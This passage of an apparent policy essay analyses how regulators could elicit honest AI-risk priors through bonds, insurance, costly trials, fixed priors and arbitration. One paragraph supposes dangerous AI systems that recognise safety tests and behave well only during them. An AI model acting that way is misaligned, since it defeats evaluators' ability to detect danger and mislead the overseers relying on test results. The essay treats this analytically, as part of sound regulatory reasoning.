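Manipulating such a market could cost very little. If the organiser ran it as a logarithmic market scoring rule with a scale of $1 million, a developer who believed the probability was 8% would lose about $8,700 on average by moving the price from 8% to 4.9%, and would gain $1 billion from the release. Other traders would normally profit by pushing the price back up. But if the regulator acts on the price and cancels all trades when it restricts the system, a trader who corrects the price to 8% also cancels their own winnings. Traders can therefore profit from knowing that the price is too low only if they leave it below 5%.

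## What could replace stated priors?

A regulator could stop asking interested people for a number and watch which risks they accept with their own money. Suppose a developer gains $1 billion from a system's release but must first deposit a bond, which it forfeits if the system proves dangerous. If $V$ is the value of release, $B$ the size of the bond and $p$ the developer's real belief, the developer goes ahead only when it expects to forfeit less than it gains:

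$$pB < V, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{V}{B}.$$

A $20 billion bond therefore puts the cut-off at 5%, as the $20 billion penalty did when the regulator paid for accuracy. The developer that believes the probability is 8% withdraws, and one that believes it is 2% pays the deposit. Neither has stated a probability that it could exaggerate.

### Liability and insurance

Legal liability has the same effect if a court makes the developer pay for the harm afterwards. It works best under strict liability, where the developer pays whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing, so releasing a system shows only that the developer expects a court to find it careful.

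Compulsory insurance makes the release depend on an insurer's estimate of the danger instead of the developer's. If the law requires $20 billion of cover, an insurer that puts the probability of danger at 2% will charge about $400 million, leaving aside its costs and profit. An insurer that puts it at 8% will charge $1.6 billion, and the developer will give up the release, because the premium exceeds the release's value of $1 billion once the insurer's estimate is above 5%. An insurer that guesses too low loses its own money.

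The developer can still influence the price. If three insurers put the probability at 3%, 6% and 9%, the developer will buy from the one that says 3%, just as a borrower goes to the bank whose model rates it safest. The developer can also hide unfavourable test results or look for a policy that defines danger narrowly. The regulator would have to write the policy terms and decide who counts as an independent insurer.

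Some evidence suggests that compulsory cover screens out risky companies. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds or buy equivalent cover for environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the industry at once. They were mostly small, with worse environmental records than the rest, and pollution fell sharply afterwards. But the Texas rule dealt with leaking wells, which are common enough for an insurer to price.

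### Losses that nobody can pay

Without a bond or insurance, a developer with $4 billion can lose at most $4 billion, however large the damages, so it will release a system whenever it believes the probability of danger is below 25%. A larger company could limit its losses in the same way by putting the system in a subsidiary with few assets. Requiring a $20 billion deposit would prevent this, but it would also exclude nearly every small developer, including those with safe systems.

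Insurers have limits too. Under a 1957 American law, the owners of nuclear reactors buy about $500 million of private cover for each site and share the cost of a larger accident, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. AI is also hard to insure because thousands of companies may use the same model, so one fault could bring all their claims at once. And insurers have no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

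The existing market is far smaller than these examples require. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. A month later the newspaper reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. A developer that could lose at most $300 million would accept any probability of danger in return for $1 billion.

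Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes charging developers for disasters that nearly happened. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a hundred smaller, related accidents happen for every catastrophe. Courts could add $10 billion in punitive damages to each smaller accident, so that the developer would face the full expected cost while it could still pay. But a court would have to decide how close each accident had come to a catastrophe, and both sides would call experts to testify about the probability.

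Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the state act as insurer and charge developers a fee that rises with the risk. The state would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and would use the Bayesian truth serum to encourage honesty. The fee would therefore still depend on stated beliefs, and the truth serum is less reliable when people start from different priors.

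### Inferring a prior from a costly trial

A company's decision to pay for a test can also reveal what it believes. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models a company that knows more than the regulator about whether its new drug works. The company must spend $c$ on a trial before it sees any result, and it gains $b$ if the regulator approves the drug. Let $\alpha$ be the significance level, the probability that a drug with no effect passes. A company that knows its drug is useless expects $\alpha b - c$ from a trial, so it stays away as long as

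$$\alpha < \frac{c}{b}.$$

Nobody then submits useless drugs, so the regulator never has to judge them. Tetenov's slides for *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017) put the average cost of late-stage trials at $119.2 million and the average gain from approval at $802 million, which gives a significance level of about 15%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the level is 2.7%. An earlier version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), proves that the rule gives a regulator with no prior the best worst-case outcome. The result suits fields in which anybody can produce a useless idea with almost no effort.

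In the running example, a dangerous system passes the safety test one time in six. If the test costs $20 million and release is worth $1 billion, a developer that knows its system is dangerous still expects about $167 million from taking the test. To deter that developer, the regulator would need a test that dangerous systems pass less than 2% of the time, or a fee of more than $167 million.

Companies are rarely certain, though. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, extend the argument to a company that has only a private prior. If a trial costs $C$ and approval is worth $R$, the company pays for the trial only if it thinks its chance of passing is at least $C/R$. Useless drugs can contribute at most $\tau$ to that chance, where $\tau$ is the significance level. Therefore

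$$P(\text{useless} \mid \text{approved}) \leq \frac{\tau R}{C}.$$

A regulator can limit useless drugs to a share $a$ of those it approves by setting the level at $\tau = aC/R$, without learning anybody's prior. For the AI developer with a $20 million test and $1 billion at stake, a tolerance of 5% gives a level of 0.1%, so a dangerous system may pass only once in a thousand attempts.

The result can be very sensitive to the level. In one example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs 1 and approval is worth 100. One company in a hundred has a promising drug with an 80% chance of working, and the others know that theirs are useless. Just below a level of 1%, only the companies with promising drugs run trials, and about 3% of approved drugs are useless by the paper's formulas. At 1%, the other companies break even and run trials too, and the share of approved drugs that are useless rises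 to about 93%.

They also apply the bound to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming $50 million in trial costs. If the agency requires two successful trials, the bound implies that at most 1.25% of approved drugs worth $1 billion are useless, and at most 12.5% of those worth $10 billion. For a drug worth $100 billion, a company would expect a $13 million profit from testing a drug it knew didn't work. They recommend setting the level by product, and suggest about a quarter of $C/R$ for drugs. Their model leaves out lawsuits, reputation and insurers that refuse to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which should further deter bad applications.

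A strict significance level also deters companies with good products. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that also choose the size of their trials, and identifies a critical level below which no company with an inferior product applies. Making the test stricter than that only drives away companies whose products are effective but would earn little. Using rough public data on three kinds of drug, the paper finds that the usual 5% level is about right at the median revenue. For a cancer drug earning about $5 billion, the critical level is between 10% and 20%. Strict tests for AI could likewise drive out small developers first.

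### Why the inference is weaker for AI

A company's willingness to pay for a drug trial is informative because most drug candidates are poor. Bates and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 abandoned candidates for each one that reaches a late-stage trial. Most AI developers, by contrast, presumably think their system is safe. Even a developer that puts the probability of danger at 60% would pay $20 million for a 40% chance of $1 billion, so willingness to pay doesn't show whether a developer's prior is 2% or 8%.

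The 5% guarantee in the AI example therefore comes almost entirely from how hard it is for a dangerous system to pass the test. Showing that dangerous systems pass less than once in a thousand attempts would require testing about 3,000 models known to be dangerous and having none pass. For the test's price to separate developers who put the probability of danger above 5% from those who put it below, even a perfect test would have to cost $950 million, nearly all the profit from a safe system. The bond separates them more cheaply because a developer forfeits it only if the system is dangerous.

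A regulator could learn more about developers' priors by letting them choose between tests. In Shi, Wainwright and Bates's *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), each option combines a significance level, a cost and a reward, and companies with different priors choose different options. Suppose that 95% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones pass a light test, while 70% of safe systems and 1% of dangerous ones pass a strict test. If the light test costs $242 million more, a developer with $1 billion at stake prefers it only when the developer's prior probability of danger is below 5%. A developer with a 2% prior expects to gain $4.8 million by choosing the light test over the strict one, and a developer with an 8% prior expects to gain the same amount by choosing the strict test.

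These margins are small, so the menu works only if the regulator knows precisely what release is worth. If it is worth $1.1 billion, every developer whose prior is below about 19% will choose the light test. Shi and colleagues show that a regulator that controls the level, cost and reward can always separate the priors at almost no extra cost. But an AI regulator does not control the reward, which is what the system earns.

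A regulator can also grant partial approval. In Bates, Jordan and colleagues' *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), the company's payoff depends on the strength of the evidence. If a dangerous system passes a $20 million test one time in six, the regulator could limit any system that passes to a trial market worth $120 million. A developer with a dangerous system would then break even on average. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to trials that change as results arrive, which may suit a release in stages.

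### How developers could game a costly trial

A developer might be able to make many attempts for one fee. If a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance of passing and the developer submits 20 slightly different versions for the same $20 million, the chance that at least one passes is about 2%, and the developer breaks even again. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus show in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that the test should become stricter to the extent that research costs do not rise with the number of claims tested.

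A developer might also exaggerate what the test will show. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, studies contracts in which the developer predicts the size of an improvement before the experiment. Under a standard reward based on the likelihood ratio, every developer with a real improvement gains by predicting a larger one. A developer with no improvement can profit by understating how noisy the measurements are. Ramdas constructs contracts that reward an honest prediction in both situations, but they require an experiment that the regulator can verify. He calls deliberate manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle", and AI companies run many of the tests on their own systems.

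### Leaving the prior to the decision-maker

The 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes tells forensic scientists to report the likelihood ratio of their findings under the two sides' accounts, which leaves the prior to the court.

A regulator could likewise set the prior itself and take only likelihood ratios from developers and advocates. Suppose it sets the prior probability of danger at 10% and a developer reports an all-clear from the test that is right five times in six. The probability of danger falls to 2.2%, and the regulator releases the system.

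However, the developer may have run the test five times and reported the best result. A dangerous system gets at least one all-clear in five independent attempts about 60% of the time, and a safe one almost always does. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the probability of danger is 6.2%, which is high enough to restrict the system. To prevent such selective reporting, the regulator would have to make developers register every test before running it.

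A likelihood ratio can also depend on a prior. "Dangerous" covers both systems that fail tests and systems that recognise tests and behave well during them. If half of all dangerous systems are deceptive and always pass, the all-clear has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to 7.2%. A developer who thinks such deception is rare and an advocate who thinks it is common can therefore report different ratios for the same result, so the regulator still has to ask them for a probability.

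Experts also tend to favour whoever pays them. In an experiment Daniel Murrie and colleagues reported in 2013, about a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored offenders' risk from the same case files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to assign higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The experts were scoring risk, not stating likelihood ratios, but nothing suggests that likelihood ratios would avoid this bias.

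### Base rates and the comparison class

A neutral body could derive the prior from past cases, much as the British Treasury's margin for optimism draws on earlier projects. A simple formula, due to Laplace, estimates the probability of danger as

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparable systems and $k$ the number that proved dangerous. Suppose companies have released 60 advanced models without a disaster. The formula gives 1.6%. Suppose instead that the body counts only five models with strong hacking skills, one of which caused serious damage. It then gives 29%, and even an all-clear from the test in the running example would leave the probability at 7.4%.

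A developer would argue for the wide class and an advocate for the narrow one, so they would end up disputing which systems count as similar instead of disputing the number. A developer could also release 60 harmless variants of old models, which would roughly halve the 1.6%. The neutral body could reduce this pressure by fixing the classes before anybody submitted a system, though a new capability might not fit any of them.

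There may be no suitable reference class for human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that we can't use the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents with mass deaths to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Car insurers can disagree about the best comparison group and still get estimates within perhaps 20% of each other. Large asteroid impacts are rare, but physics lets us estimate their frequency from the thousands of small ones on record. Neither method works for extinction from AI. The objection is weaker for narrower dangers, such as a model helping someone break into a computer network, because such incidents have happened.

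### Priors fixed in advance

Medical statisticians have long dealt with researchers who hope that a treatment works. In *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (1994), David Spiegelhalter, Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar proposed judging a trial from two opposing priors. The sceptical prior is centred on no effect and allows only a small chance, such as 5%, of the benefit the researchers hope for. The enthusiastic prior is centred on that benefit and allows a small chance of no benefit. A trial can stop early with a positive result if its data would convince even someone who started with the sceptical prior that the treatment works, or with a negative result if they would make even someone who started with the enthusiastic prior doubt it.

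Suppose researchers hope to cut deaths by 10 percentage points, and their trial estimates a cut of 8 points with a standard error of 4. The probability that the treatment helps is 97.7% without any prior opinion, 95.3% under the sceptical prior and 99.5% under the enthusiastic one. If the standard of proof is 97.5%, the sceptic needs more data.

For AI, a regulator could fix the two priors at 20% and 1%, the ends of the range in the running example. It would release a system when even the 20% prior fell below the danger threshold and restrict it when even the 1% prior reached that threshold. An all-clear test result would lower the 20% prior to 4.8%, so the regulator would release the system. A warning would raise the 1% prior to 4.8%, just short of restriction, so the regulator would order another test. This resembles a set-based rule, except that nobody can widen the range by reporting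 an extreme prior.

The parties would still lobby over the two numbers, and developers as a group would want both to be low. But they would have to lobby before anyone knew which system the numbers would be applied to, when a single company has less to gain.

### What the FDA asks of a company's prior

The FDA lets companies propose priors, which it then examines. Its draft guidance of January 2026, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, covers trials whose main analysis combines new data with a prior. Ji (2026) writes in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that companies should justify the prior, define success explicitly and work out beforehand, often by simulation, how often the design would reach the wrong answer. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods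 in drug and biologic trials* that companies must show that earlier data will not bias the result. The FDA describes the draft's recommendations as non-binding.

Ji notes that companies can calibrate a Bayesian design to the traditional error rates. This can remove the gain from exaggeration entirely. If an ineffective treatment in the example above is allowed to pass only 2.5% of the time, the estimated cut must be at least 7.84 points, whichever prior the company uses. The required posterior probability is 99.4% with the enthusiastic prior and 94.9% with the sceptical one, but both correspond to the same trial result.

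Without this calibration, a company that stated the enthusiastic prior and had to reach 97.5% would need an estimate of only 5.05 points. An ineffective treatment would produce an estimate that high about 10% of the time. The more evidence the prior is allowed to replace, the more a company can gain by exaggerating it, so a regulator has to decide case by case how much to allow. A drug company can often support its prior with earlier trials of the same drug, but an AI developer may have nothing comparable for a new capability.

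### Adopting one side's number whole

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a number and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Major League Baseball settles some salary disputes this way. The aim is to punish exaggeration, since the arbitrator will choose the opponent's number if it is more reasonable.

The method does not make the two sides agree. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, derives the offers that each side makes when neither knows exactly what the arbitrator thinks. The arbitrator picks the lower offer if their own view is below the midpoint of the two. By raising its offer, the higher side gains more if it wins but becomes less likely to win. If both sides are neutral about risk and the arbitrator's view follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, these effects balance when the offers are

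$$\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma \approx 2.5\,\sigma$$

apart. Suppose a developer and an advocate dispute how much the developer should spend on safety, and both expect the regulator to favour about $50 million, with a standard deviation of $10 million. They will propose about $37 million and $63 million. If they know half as much about the regulator's view, so that the standard deviation is $20 million, they will propose about $25 million and $75 million.

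Farber also shows that the side that dislikes risk more makes the more reasonable offer and wins more often. A small charity facing a rich developer might therefore give a more moderate number because it can't risk losing, whatever it believes.

For a yes-or-no verdict, the method would eliminate extreme reports. If the advocate states 5%, a developer who wants release does best by stating just under 5%, because a lower number would lose whenever the regulator's estimate was closer to 5%. The same reasoning, in reverse, discourages the advocate from stating a higher number. The regulator then releases the system exactly when its own estimate is below the threshold, and the two reports contain no information about what anyone believes.

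Arbitrators seem to behave as this theory assumes. In Farber and Bazerman's *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (1986), practising arbitrators decided 25 hypothetical cases. Under final-offer rules, their choices fitted a model in which they pick the offer closest to what they consider the right award. Their idea of the right award was much the same when they could choose any figure. But a labour arbitrator can look at comparable wages, whereas a regulator that needs help with a prior may have no view of its own to compare with the offers.

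Final-offer rules may also encourage settlements. *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining* reports that more than 80% of baseball salary negotiations eligible for arbitration are settled first, and attributes this to risk aversion on at least one side. However, Bazerman and Farber calculated that the range of settlements both sides should prefer to arbitration was larger under conventional rules than under final-offer rules. A settlement between an AI developer and an advocate could also leave out the people the system might harm.

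### Doing without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on anyone's probability of AI catastrophe, whether or not that person has a stake in the decision. They recognise three ways to justify such a number: past cases, a reliable theory, or the judgement of a forecaster with a good record. They find no suitable past cases and no theory. A good record would not help either, because it comes from predicting more common events. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Reliably telling which was better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

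They also argue that a government can't legitimately limit people's freedom without giving them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. So they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasting nearer and better-defined things, such as economic effects.

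Some policies fit that description, or nearly fit it. Suppose that monitoring a system after release costs 0.01 in the units of the running example and halves the harm if the system is dangerous. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above about 0.1%. All five reporters would support it, even if the developer who believes the probability is 1% divided that figure by nine, so nobody would gain much by arguing about the prior.

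A choice between release and restriction is harder to settle this way. With the costs in the running example, an official who releases a system is acting as if the probability of danger were below 5%, even if no one has written down a number. A reader of the essay similarly argued that if the probabilities are too uncertain to justify restrictions, they are also too uncertain to show that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also make sense if the risk is high.

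The reply shows that leaving out the number does not protect anyone from an exaggerated prior. A developer that can't state a prior of 1% can still understate the danger by calling it "very unlikely". But the reply does not prove that the official has a definite belief. Someone could release one system and restrict a similar one for reasons that no single probability would explain, and an official who refuses to compare the two harms has no threshold to reveal.
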